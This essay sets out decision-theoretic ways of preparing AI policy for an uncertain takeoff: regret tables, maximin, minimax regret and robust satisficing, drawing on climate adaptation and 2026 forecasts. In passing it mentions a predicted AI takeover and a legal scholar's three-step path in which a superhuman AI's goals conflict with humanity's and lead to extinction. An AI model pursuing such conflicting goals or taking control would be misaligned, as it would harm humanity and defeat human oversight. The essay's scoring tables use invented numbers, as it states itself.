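# No-regret and robust preparation for an uncertain AI takeoff

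## What is uncertain about AI takeoff, and what counts as a no-regret measure

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody knows when it will begin or how long it will last, and some researchers doubt that it will happen at all. Governments and AI companies have to decide what to do before they find out. A popular suggestion is to start with no-regret measures, which leave us no worse off than doing nothing, whatever happens. The idea owes much to work on adapting to climate change, and writers on AI have applied it to things as different as model testing, power stations and whistleblower protection.

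The speed of takeoff depends heavily on automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human involvement. If each generation can build the next one in less time, years of progress might happen in months. The process would be slow, however, if research also needs things that software cannot speed up, such as new chip plants or long experiments.

Writers define "fast" and "slow" takeoff differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND Corporation, compares two well-known definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses elapsed time, calling a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades to centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses economic growth. He calls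 a takeoff slow if output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, which would still be extremely rapid growth by historical standards. For planners, the useful distinction is whether institutions have time to react. By that measure, a fast takeoff takes months or a few years, and a slow one takes decades.

### Four futures

When an AI takeoff starts and how fast it proceeds are separate questions. It could start soon (by the early 2030s) or late (in the 2040s or after), and it could be fast or slow, which gives four combinations. The scenarios below illustrate these combinations and are not predictions.

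- Soon and fast: in 2027 a leading company finds that its AI systems do better research alone than its best people do without them. A year later the systems inside the company are far ahead of any human, while the products on sale have hardly changed. Ministers hear about it from the company, or from an accident.
- Soon and slow: by 2029 AI systems match good professionals at desk work and do most AI research. Progress then waits on electricity, chip plants and experiments that cannot be rushed. The systems need another twenty years to leave people far behind, and voters have several elections in which to argue about it.
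- Late and fast: present methods stall in the 2030s. In 2052 a small team finds a better one and can run it at full scale at once, because the world has been building data centres for decades. Takeoff is over within eighteen months. The agencies that governments founded in the 2020s to watch for it closed long ago for lack of anything to do.
- Late and slow: AI reaches human level in the 2050s and goes far beyond it only in the 2080s. Hospitals, insurers and courts rewrite their rules as they go along, much as factory owners once rebuilt their workshops around electric motors.

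Many scenarios fall between these extremes. Sarma and colleagues treat how fast new abilities spread through the economy as a separate question from takeoff. Some researchers worry most about rapid progress inside laboratories with little spread outside them, because outsiders would see very little until companies decided to release something.

### What forecasters said in 2026

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which automated research sets off a very rapid takeoff. Its members publish revisions to their forecasts, and in April 2026 the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave earlier dates for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents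 had improved faster than either expected, and the length of task that AI systems can complete had also grown faster than they expected in tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities.

In August the AI Futures Project added a simpler way to estimate such dates. It defines *u* as the speed at which engineers at AI companies write code with AI help, divided by their speed without it. It then assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a constant interval and calculates when *u* will reach the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present *u* of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. With these guesses, *u* − 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

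Small changes to the inputs move the date a lot. A METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from a speed-up of 1.2 puts the date in spring 2029. Keeping the starting speed-up of 2 but using a doubling time of 3.5 months, which is roughly what surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic suggest after a correction, puts it in late 2027. Nobody knows the inputs well enough to choose among these dates. All of them assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company holding it back.

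METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the AI-driven part of the speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They use the term for roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

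Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. This does not strongly contradict METR's estimate, because METR's range extends well below a factor of two and a recent doubling would not yet be sustained. Still, the November forecast relies heavily on a single estimate for a single company.

Other readers of the METR estimate stopped short of that conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the baseline. By thezvi's account, Christiano went further than most, predicting very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and calling for a pause. His earlier work is a standard source for the view that takeoff will be gradual, so his prediction is a reminder that a continuous takeoff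 can also be short. By 19 November the defence press was covering the story, and Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported experts as saying that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.

AI researchers as a group have given much later dates. The most recent large survey that Sarma and colleagues could cite in early 2026 was from 2023. Its median estimate for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. The survey was done long before METR's estimate, and some of the researchers may have changed their minds since.

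The fullest case for a slow takeoff is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products, and both from the slower process of people and firms changing how they work. Electric dynamos had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first generating station, because factories first had to change their layout, organisation and hiring. Narayanan and Kapoor thought generative AI looked similar. Some 40 per cent of American adults used it in August 2024, but their use came to only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

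Those adoption figures are old by now, but the argument does not depend on them much, since the essay claims it applies even if progress in AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast. The essay holds that benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it. A finding about the speed of research inside Anthropic therefore does not undermine this position unless a system can do great harm before anyone has chosen to deploy it, which is what people who fear a rapid takeoff believe. The essay also rejects the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent, so the future it describes resembles the late and slow takeoff without quite being a takeoff.

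### Why the forecasts differ so much

Different definitions probably account for part of the gap between Kokotajlo's forecast and those of the surveyed researchers, since an automated coder is a much lower bar than a machine that outperforms humans at every task. Wording matters even within one questionnaire. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years after the median for machines that do every task better than people. The time needed to deploy such machines might explain some of that interval, but hardly all of it. Framing the same definition differently moved the answers by another ten to fifteen years.

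Even with careful definitions, people would still disagree about whether more computing power and data can bring present methods to human level. They also disagree about what happens once AI does AI research. Some expect a feedback loop that speeds up progress. Others expect that improvements will get harder to find, or that limits on hardware and data will slow progress, so that a decade or more separates fully automated research from superintelligence.

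The signs now visible are consistent with both an approaching takeoff and continued progress at the present pace. More automation in laboratories might mean that takeoff is near, but Sarma and colleagues point out that companies might also need it just to maintain that pace. The companies hold the best evidence, such as internal productivity measurements and records of who or what wrote the code.

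People with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach quite different conclusions. Planners call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties do not know or do not agree on how actions lead to outcomes or how likely those outcomes are. With ordinary risk, an insurer can estimate the odds from past cases. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that AI catastrophe has no class of similar past events and no precise model, so any probability assigned to it is only a personal judgement. On this view, multiplying that probability by the size of the harm gives no sound basis for policy.

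Forethought's *Broad Timelines* takes a position between trusting forecasts and dismissing them as worthless. It notes that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus went from about fifty years until artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about five over a five-year period, while substantial disagreement remained. It advises spreading one's expectations over a wide range of dates instead of picking one. Whether one accepts this view or dismisses forecasts entirely, a plan that works in only one of the four futures is risky.

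### The vocabulary of planning without a forecast

A little notation keeps the terms apart. Write *V*(*m*, *f*) for the value of measure *m* in future *f*, after subtracting every cost, and *V*(0, *f*) for the value of doing nothing. A measure is no-regret if

*V*(*m*, *f*) ≥ *V*(0, *f*) for every future *f* under consideration.

A measure is not no-regret if it does net harm in even one of the futures considered. The test therefore depends on which futures the analyst lists, and an analyst can make almost any measure pass by leaving out those in which it does harm.

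"Every cost" includes some that are hard to see. Sarma and colleagues list several costs of over-preparing: money and staff diverted from present problems, compliance burdens that large firms bear more easily than start-ups, and research that people don't do because the rules discourage them. They note that no one can count the innovations that were never pursued.

Few measures meet that standard. A low-regret measure may lose a little in some futures but gains much more in others. Fire insurance is an example, since most buyers never make a claim but few regret buying it. A robust measure or plan does acceptably well over a wide range of futures, even if it is the best in none. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses "robust" more strictly, for policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, when their key assumptions turn out to be wrong, which is close to no-regret. thezvi applies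 the ordinary sense to timing, arguing that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback if the crucial events come later.

Regret itself, in decision theory, is the gap in a given future between the result of the chosen measure and the result of the best available one. The names are unfortunate here. A no-regret measure can carry a great deal of regret in this sense, because doing slightly better than nothing may still be far worse than what somebody could have done. (In machine learning, "no-regret" describes something else again, an algorithm whose average shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight shrinks to zero as the rounds go on.)

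Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A city that leaves a flood plain empty gives up some rent each year, but it can still build there in 2040 if the floods do not come, whereas it could not easily move houses it had already built.

### The climate origins, and a warning from Michigan

That example comes from climate adaptation, where planners faced a similar problem earlier. A drain or a sea wall may have to last for a century, and climate models disagree about the weather it will be exposed to. In *Strategies to Adapt to an Uncertain Climate Change* (2009), the economist Stéphane Hallegatte proposed that planners stop waiting for a better forecast and look for strategies that work without one, of which he described five kinds.

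- No-regret strategies pay off even if the climate stays as it is. Mending leaks in water pipes is the usual example.
- Reversible strategies keep the cost of being wrong low. Restrictive land-use planning is one, since a council can lift a building ban far more cheaply than it can abandon a suburb.
- Safety-margin strategies buy extra capacity while it is cheap. Water managers in Copenhagen sized new drains for run-off 70 per cent above the current level, partly to allow for a growing population, because enlarging a drain after burying it costs far more.
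- Soft strategies rely on institutions and information instead of concrete. Early-warning systems and evacuation plans belong here.
- Shorter-horizon strategies avoid commitments that outlast anyone's ability to predict. A forester can plant species that are ready to fell sooner.

Of these measures, only the pipes are supposed to pay for themselves in every case. An oversized drain is wasted money if the rain never comes, and a building ban deprives someone of the use of the land. Such strategies are mostly low-regret and often good, but a planner who advertises them as free will have trouble when they have to be paid for.

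Even supposedly free measures need checking. Hallegatte also counted better insulation of buildings as no-regret, reasoning that the energy saved can often repay the extra cost within a few years. The economists Meredith Fowlie, Michael Greenstone and Catherine Wolfram tested a closely related claim in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (2018). They studied about 30,000 Michigan households eligible for the federal Weatherization Assistance Program, which insulates and repairs the homes of low-income families for free.

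The researchers could not ethically deny free insulation to people entitled to it, so they randomised the encouragement to apply. One randomly chosen group got home visits, phone calls and help with the paperwork, while the others could apply in the ordinary way. Because the groups differed only by chance, any later difference in their average energy use had to come from the additional homes that joined the programme because of the encouragement. Dividing that difference by the difference in take-up gives the average effect on those homes.

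Energy use in weatherized homes fell by 10 to 20 per cent, less than a third of what the programme's engineering model had projected. The work cost around $5,000 per home, about twice the value of the energy it saved. The researchers found no sign that the homes were significantly warmer, which is evidence against the common explanation that families turn up the heating once it becomes cheaper. After including wider benefits to society, such as less pollution, they estimated the return on the investment at about minus 7.8 per cent a year.

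This was one programme in one state, and it retrofitted old houses. Insulating a new building while the walls are still open is probably a better investment. But the trial gives reason to doubt any measure that is called no-regret on the basis of a projection. Insulation had a plausible mechanism, long experience and an engineering model behind it, and the model was still wrong by a factor of three. Most measures to prepare for AI takeoff have a plausible mechanism but neither long experience nor an engineering model to support them.

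### An early list for AI

An early use of the phrase "no regret" in AI policy is in *Import AI 405* (Clark, 2025), the 24 March 2025 issue of a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. He believed that powerful AI would probably arrive within the current US presidential term, but he was uneasy about recommending policies that make sense only if it does. He described what he had advocated so far as minimal "no regret" actions, useful on both short and long timelines, whether powerful AI came in 2030, 2035 or 2040. These were outside organisations able to measure and evaluate AI systems, government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chip manufacturing and electricity generation, and better security at the leading AI developers. Three weeks later, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay gave the same label to a rather different set of measures, from support for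 a free press to protection for whistleblowers.

Clark explains the benefits of each action on his list but does not count its costs, so by the strict definition the "no-regret" label is a hypothesis. He also considers different arrival dates but not different takeoff speeds, although the four futures differ in both. Chip plants and power stations look like the weakest entries because they take years to build and are hard to reverse, and more computing power might bring on the takeoff they are meant to prepare for.

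Clark himself had a different and bigger doubt, which was whether the four actions would be enough if powerful systems arrived at the end of 2026 or in 2027. He answered, "Almost certainly not!" Twenty months later, everyone who wrote the AI Futures Project's November update expected 2027. A measure can be harmless in all four futures and still do far too little in the one that happens.

For very short timelines, Clark considered a set of measures he called "regretful actions", which would have significant drawbacks if the forecast proved wrong. Developers could adopt security so tight that it made their staff miserable, and the staff might abandon it altogether after a few quiet years. Governments could require outside testing before any release, but this would create friction for developers and provoke a political backlash like the one over California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. People with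 short timelines could dramatise particular misuses of AI to get policymakers' attention, but this might discredit them or, worse, lead others to copy the misuses. Clark gave no rule for deciding when such measures are worth their drawbacks, and said that finding sensible answers would take a larger conversation.

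## Comparing measures with a regret table

Clark left open when a measure is worth its drawbacks. That question is easier to answer when a table compares the rival measures. The numbers in the example below are invented and are not evidence about which AI policy is best.

A hypothetical government has the money and political attention for one large programme. It could build expertise by hiring a few hundred people able to test advanced models. It could build defences by repairing vital software and preparing for engineered pandemics. It could restrict development now by capping the computing power that companies may use to train a model. Or it could wait. Each entry in the table is an option's net benefit, in points, compared with doing nothing.

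| | Soon-fast | Soon-slow | Late-fast | Late-slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build expertise | 10 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Build defences | 30 | 40 | 35 | −10 |
| Restrict now | 60 | 20 | −10 | −40 |

The numbers are based on rough reasoning. A cap that begins shortly before a fast takeoff might provide extra time when it matters most, so it scores 60. If takeoff is decades away and gradual, the same cap holds back useful products for very little benefit, so it scores −40. Defences lose some value in the late-slow scenario because masks expire and software goes out of use before anyone needs the protection. Expertise never helps enormously, but a regulator who understands the technology is of some use even in quiet decades.

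In the notation used earlier, the regret of measure *m* in future *f* is

*R*(*m*, *f*) = max over *k* of *V*(*k*, *f*) − *V*(*m*, *f*),

where *k* runs over every option on the list. In soon-fast the best result is restriction's 60, so the regret is 60 for waiting, 50 for expertise, 30 for defences and 0 for restriction. The best results in the other columns are 40, 35 and 5.

| | Soon-fast | Soon-slow | Late-fast | Late-slow | Largest regret |
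|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60 | 40 | 35 | 5 | 60 |
| Build expertise | 50 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Build defences | 30 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Restrict now | 0 | 20 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Apart from waiting, which passes trivially, only "build expertise" is strictly no-regret, since it beats doing nothing in all four futures. Yet "build defences" has the smallest maximum regret. A government that had only hired testers would give up 50 points if a fast takeoff happened in the early 2030s.

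### What the usual rules recommend

Waiting can be ruled out because expertise does better in every column. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree that options dominated in this way should be rejected, and the hard part is choosing among the remaining options. Three rules for making that choice are prominent.

- Maximin selects the option with the best worst result. The worst results are 5 for expertise, −10 for defences and −40 for restriction, so the choice is expertise.
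- Minimax regret selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is defences.
- Expected value multiplies each entry by the probability of its future, adds up the row and selects the highest total. With equal odds the totals are 15 for expertise, 23.75 for defences and 7.5 for restriction, so the choice is defences. With 70 per cent on soon-fast and 10 per cent on each other future, they are 12, 27.5 and 39, and restriction wins.

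An advocate of any of the three programmes could therefore find a respectable rule to support it. If the other futures share the remaining probability equally, restriction overtakes defences once the probability of soon-fast reaches about 51 per cent, and well-informed people could easily disagree about whether it is that high. A government that restricts when all the futures are really equally likely loses 16.25 points on average compared with building defences, while one that builds defences when soon-fast really has a 70 per cent chance loses an average of 11.5 compared with restricting.

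The maximin result also depends on measuring everything against doing nothing. Suppose an unprepared world would suffer a catastrophe worth −200 points in soon-fast, while the starting point in the other futures is still zero. The totals for soon-fast become −200 for waiting, −190 for expertise, −170 for defences and −140 for restriction. These are the worst results in their rows, so maximin switches to restriction. The other rules' choices don't change, because the same 200 points come off every option in the column. Zachary (2016) observes more generally, in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, that adding a constant to the costs of one scenario can change the maximin choice but leaves every regret the same.

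This sensitivity is behind a common complaint about maximin. As Puppe and Schlag (2006) put it, the rule concentrates on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. If every available plan does badly in some disaster, a maximin planner will choose the one that does slightly better there, even if it gives up large gains everywhere else. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, list avoiding this behaviour as one of the attractions of minimax regret. They also compared the rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, with costs drawn between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.3286 under minimax regret and 0.3429 under the cost version of maximin. The advantage is modest, and the problems were very simple.

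DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) applied minimax regret to climate policy in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*. They considered cases where planners know neither the correct climate model nor how heavily to discount the welfare of later generations. Their analysis pointed to a relatively low discount rate of 2 per cent.

### How an option nobody picks can change the choice

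Suppose a minister proposes another option, "speed up deployment", which would subsidise AI products and remove rules that delay them. Its net benefits are −60, 10, 0 and 50. The best available result in late-slow rises from 5 to 50, so every other option's regret there rises by 45.

| | Soon-fast | Soon-slow | Late-fast | Late-slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60 | 40 | 35 | 50 | 60 |
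| Build expertise | 50 | 20 | 10 | 45 | 50 |
| Build defences | 30 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Restrict now | 0 | 20 | 45 | 90 | 90 |
| Speed up deployment | 120 | 30 | 35 | 0 | 120 |

Adding the new option changes the minimax-regret choice from defences to expertise, even though nobody picks the new option itself. It comes last under both minimax regret and maximin, and its expected value is zero at equal odds. If the government compared only defences and expertise, minimax regret would still favour defences, with a maximum regret of 15 against 20 for expertise.

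This violates the principle that decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that adding an option should not change the choice unless the new option is chosen. It would be odd for a committee to prefer defences, hear a proposal that it immediately rejects, and then fund expertise instead. Zachary calls this sensitivity to rejected options "dubious", and interested parties can exploit it.

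Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly the best in at least one scenario, adding a suitable new option can make it the minimax-regret choice. A campaigner for restriction could do this here by proposing a worldwide moratorium worth 100 points in soon-fast and −150 in each of the other futures. Adding the moratorium to the original four options raises the maximum regret to 100 for waiting, 90 for expertise and 70 for defences. Restriction stays at 45 and becomes the minimax-regret choice. The moratorium itself has a maximum regret of 190, so the rule would not select it.

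Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, replies that breaking the independence principle matters only through its effect on welfare. Dominitz and Manski (2026) develop the point in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, distinguishing the study of ideal rationality from the practical aim of helping people make better decisions. On the practical view, a planner has no special reason to be consistent across hypothetical menus.

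Another reply is that minimax regret satisfies a weaker version of the principle. Adding an option that is not strictly the best in any future leaves the regrets of the other options unchanged, so it cannot affect the choice among them. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that the rule is therefore immune to the decoy effect, in which people are drawn to a product because a clearly inferior one is next to it. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) also builds on the weaker principle. "Speed up deployment" changes the result only because it is the best option in late-slow, and a government that adds it to the table has learned of a possible 50-point gain it had overlooked.

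That reply is only partly convincing. The news about late-slow adds 45 points of regret to both defences and expertise, so the gap between them in that future is still 15 points, but the maximum regret for defences is now in a different column. The weaker principle doesn't stop the moratorium trick either, since the campaigner claims that the moratorium would be the best option in one future. A planner would have to challenge that claim directly, or settle the list of options before anyone calculates the scores.

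Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median option in each future, because one extreme proposal has less effect on a median than on a maximum. In the example, defences then remain the choice when the moratorium is added, but adding "speed up deployment" still moves the choice to expertise. Anderson and Zachary also prove that among rules that rank options by a continuous, non-decreasing function of their ordinary regrets, only those equivalent to expected cost satisfy the full principle. Someone who wants to use regrets without any dependence on the menu therefore has to use probabilities, at least implicitly.

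Minimax regret can also give strange results when governments run several programmes at once. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, each of two unrelated projects costs 3 in one scenario and saves 4 in another. Under the rule, each project is worth doing when judged alone. But when the two are judged together, the maximum regret is 8 for doing neither, 4 for doing one and 6 for doing both, so minimising it means doing only one.

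### The choice of futures matters as much

Britain has used minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", to decide how much electricity generating capacity to secure. Too little capacity risks blackouts, and too much wastes money. For the winter of 2019–20, the system operator National Grid considered 19 scenarios and variants, valuing each megawatt-hour of lost supply at £17,000 and each megawatt of new capacity at £49,000 a year. Zachary reworked the analysis and got 47.8 gigawatts, almost exactly the official recommendation of 47.9. Only two of the 19 scenarios determined that answer, both minor variants, one with low demand and one with a cold winter. The other 17 could have changed considerably without affecting it.

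Some of this follows from the mathematics. When the decision is a single quantity and the cost curves are convex, two scenarios are always enough to determine the result. When the decision involves separate projects, more scenarios can matter. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three projects and five scenarios in which removing any one scenario changes the decision. So a planner who avoids arbitrary probabilities may instead rely on an arbitrary choice of extreme scenarios. The expert panel that reviews the British analysis for the government raised a similar concern in 2021.

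The British answer itself was sound enough, since giving all 19 scenarios equal probability produced 48.0 gigawatts, a negligible difference. Zachary attributes this to cost curves of similar shape and scenarios spread fairly evenly between the extremes. The AI example has neither feature, so the decision rules can't be expected to agree as closely there.

Leaving a future out altogether distorts the comparison most. Without late-slow, for example, defences would count as no-regret. Dominitz and Manski propose a compromise that gives each future a degree of membership between 0 and 1, according to how firmly it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to one. If late-slow has a membership of 0.8 in the five-option table and the other futures have 1, the regret of defences in late-slow falls from 60 to 48, and defences again beat expertise.

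Dominitz and Manski find that weighted versions of expected value and minimax regret always pass some basic tests of reasonableness, while weighted maximin often fails them. They also allow for a leftover future that nobody has described, provided the planner can set limits on how good or bad it might be. Deciding what to include is still a matter of judgement, and changing 1 to 0.8 was enough to reverse the result.

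### Settling for good enough

Many planners who face deep uncertainty prefer to look for a robust option rather than the best one. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, who use computers to test plans against large numbers of simulated futures, recommend this approach. Philosophers call the norm robust satisficing, where "satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for accepting what is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine whether it makes sense as a rule for choosing in *Tough enough?*.

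In the example, suppose that a result of at least 20 points is good enough. Defences reach this in three futures, while expertise and restriction each reach it in two. If 5 points is enough, expertise qualifies in all four futures, more than any other measure. With a threshold of zero, waiting ties with expertise, although expertise is better in every column. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that reaching the threshold could be necessary but not sufficient for choosing an option, which would let the planner then discard dominated options such as waiting. The strict no-regret test is robust satisficing with a threshold of zero and no exceptions, so it needs the same correction.

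Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether the norm relies on hidden probabilities. Counting the futures in which an option succeeds amounts to giving each future the same probability. With a threshold of 20, expertise and restriction each succeed in two futures. If an analyst splits soon-fast into one version led by a company and another led by a state, with the same payoffs in both, restriction succeeds in three futures and expertise in two, although only the analyst's list has changed.

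A more sophisticated planner could count probability distributions instead of futures, and choose the option whose expected value is good enough under the largest share of the distributions the evidence allows. But measuring that share looks like assigning probabilities to probabilities, and the statistician Leonard Savage objected that such second-order probabilities reduce to ordinary ones. For example, someone who thinks the right probability for soon-fast is equally likely to be 70 per cent or 25 per cent has, in effect, a probability of 47.5 per cent.

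Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible answer, though they are unsure how many people it will persuade. If the evidence is too vague to support any exact probability, no distribution is the correct one, so a measure of how many distributions favour an option is not a probability that the option is right. This answer does not help a planner who counts futures, since exactly one of those will happen. It also fits poorly with planners' common habit of calling the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist.

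They also ask why a planner who wants robustness should accept a good enough option instead of looking for the one that is best in the widest range of cases. Their answer, from voting theory, is that choosing whatever is best most often resembles an election in which each voter names one candidate, and similar candidates can split the vote. If each future has one vote, defences win with two, against one each for expertise and restriction. If the defence programme is replaced with two nearly identical versions, one slightly better in soon-slow and the other slightly better in late-fast, each gets one vote and the result is a four-way tie. Under approval voting, where each voter supports every acceptable candidate, each version would keep three votes at the 20-point threshold.

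This defence works only with a fixed threshold. Lempert and his colleagues usually define "good enough" as low regret, which brings the menu problem back. If the standard is a regret of at most 20, defences and expertise each meet it in three futures, and restriction meets it in two. After the minister proposes "speed up deployment", all three meet it in two futures, so restriction now ties for first. Lempert's group prefers regret because decision-makers do not want to look foolish afterwards. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) criticises this sort of reasoning, arguing that sparing decision-makers discomfort is not a sound basis for a decision.

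For catastrophic risks, a fixed threshold has another advantage. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that a runaway greenhouse effect that nobody could have prevented would still be a catastrophe, even though everyone's regret would be zero. They reach no firm verdict on robust satisficing. Other voting systems also avoid relying on first choices alone, and some need no threshold. There is also little track record, because it is too early to see the long-term results of decisions made this way.

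### Rough probabilities and the worst case

The philosopher John Broome, writing about climate change, advises people to keep using expected value even when the evidence does not determine the odds, and to "do your best with probabilities and values". His confidence in the rule has a mathematical basis in Savage's 1954 theorem, which shows that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. Those conditions include the independence principle, which minimax regret violates in some form, so how persuasive the theorem is depends partly on whether Manski is right to discount that principle.

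Probabilities can help a government choose a plan even when it is unsure of them. In the example, it only needs to know whether the probability of soon-fast is well above or well below 51 per cent, and if it cannot tell, it has learned that the choice between restriction and defences is close. The usual objection is that the plan that is best under one's best guess may be terrible under other guesses that the evidence does not exclude. A government that puts soon-fast at 55 per cent will restrict, and loses 40 points if takeoff comes late and slowly. This is a stronger reason to avoid relying on a single estimate than to avoid using probabilities altogether.

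Some lawyers would give the worst case priority. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) responds to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued in the newsletter *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to justify restricting people's freedom. He replies that governments have long regulated dangers they could not calculate precisely, such as pandemics and genetic modification. He cites a widely held view in the regulatory literature that maximin is appropriate when a new technology carries a nontrivial but uncertain risk of catastrophe. He says most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more, and concludes that meaningful regulation is better than waiting for the risks to become measurable.

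In the invented example, this argument works only if soon-fast includes the catastrophe of −200 and the catastrophe is worst without regulation. Critics of restriction have their own worst case, in which a cap halts one country's progress and a less careful rival takes the lead. If that outcome were worth −250, maximin would reject restriction. The word "nontrivial" also requires governments to judge roughly how probable a disaster is. Without it, maximin would oblige them to guard against any disaster that someone could imagine.

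Tokson thinks that they can. He divides the path to extinction into three steps: people build an AI far more capable than themselves, its goals conflict with theirs, and humanity dies out as a result. Each step has partial precedents, such as machines that already outperform people in narrow fields, systems that pursued their instructions in unwanted ways, and species that humans or invasive animals drove to extinction. Multiplying the estimates for the steps gives a rough total, provided each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Errors in the estimates also multiply. For example, estimates of 50, 20 and 20 per cent give a total of 2 per cent, but halving all three reduces it to 0.25 per cent.

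Even so, this rough range is more informative than a refusal to estimate. It also weakens the case for maximin, because a government with rough odds can use them to weigh the benefits it would lose. Tokson accepts that regulation might be unjustified if those lost benefits probably outweigh the harms. His argument is strong against doing nothing merely because the risk is uncertain, but it is less useful for choosing between defences and a cap.

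### How one hidden cost ends a no-regret claim

"Build expertise" has a positive benefit in every column of the table, but its safety margin is small. Its benefit in late-slow is only 5 points, so an overlooked loss of more than 5 points in that future would end its no-regret status. For example, if the programme drew skilled engineers away from hospitals and water companies for thirty years, and this caused a loss of 6 points that was missing from the table, the benefit would fall to −1.

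In the soon-fast future, the measure can do up to 10 points of harm before its net benefit turns negative. A government might recruit its testers from the companies' own safety teams just as takeoff begins, or reassure the public on the basis of tests that missed something. If either did 12 points of harm, the net benefit would fall to −2 and the measure would no longer be no-regret, whatever happened in the other three futures.

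The 6-point cost in late-slow would also change the maximin choice to waiting, but the minimax-regret choice among the original four options would still be defences. Errors of this size are quite possible. In the Michigan insulation trial, engineers had overestimated the energy savings by a factor of three. If the 5 points for expertise came from 15 points of benefit minus 10 of cost, correcting the same error would reduce the benefit to 5 and the total to −5.

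### Five checks for any measure

Planners don't have reliable payoff numbers for real measures, but they can still ask the questions that determine the table's entries, which are much the same each time.

1. Does it pay in all four futures? A planner should look for the future in which the measure does worst, after counting every cost, since a no-regret claim is only as good as that entry. If the measure loses there, its supporters should say how much and argue that the gains elsewhere are worth it.
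2. What does it cost if AI stalls? Even late-slow ends in a takeoff, so a permanent stall needs a column of its own. Running costs matter most here. A programme that costs one point a year and achieves nothing has lost 30 points after three decades.
3. How will rivals react? A regret table normally assumes that the futures stay the same whatever the planner chooses. Anderson and Zachary make this assumption while noting that some decisions make the outcomes that favour them more likely. If a measure leads rival companies or states to hurry, its race cost lowers its payoffs and may also make soon-fast more probable.
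4. Can anyone misuse it, and can a later government undo it? A team that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. Being able to cancel a measure limits the loss if it was a mistake, and so preserves option value. It also means that a bored or hostile government can cancel a good measure shortly before a late takeoff.
5. Will it be ready in time? A measure whose lead time is longer than the warning time may cost its full price and deliver little. If the defences in the original table were only partly built when a fast takeoff began, their benefit in soon-fast might be 10 points instead of 30. Their maximum regret would then be 50, and the minimax-regret choice would become restriction.

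## Stress-testing a plan over many futures

A regret table with four columns puts every soon-fast takeoff in the same column, but a three-year takeoff might leave time to finish a programme that would still be half built after a six-month one. Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method from RAND, replaces the four columns with hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, which analysts use to find the conditions under which a plan fails.

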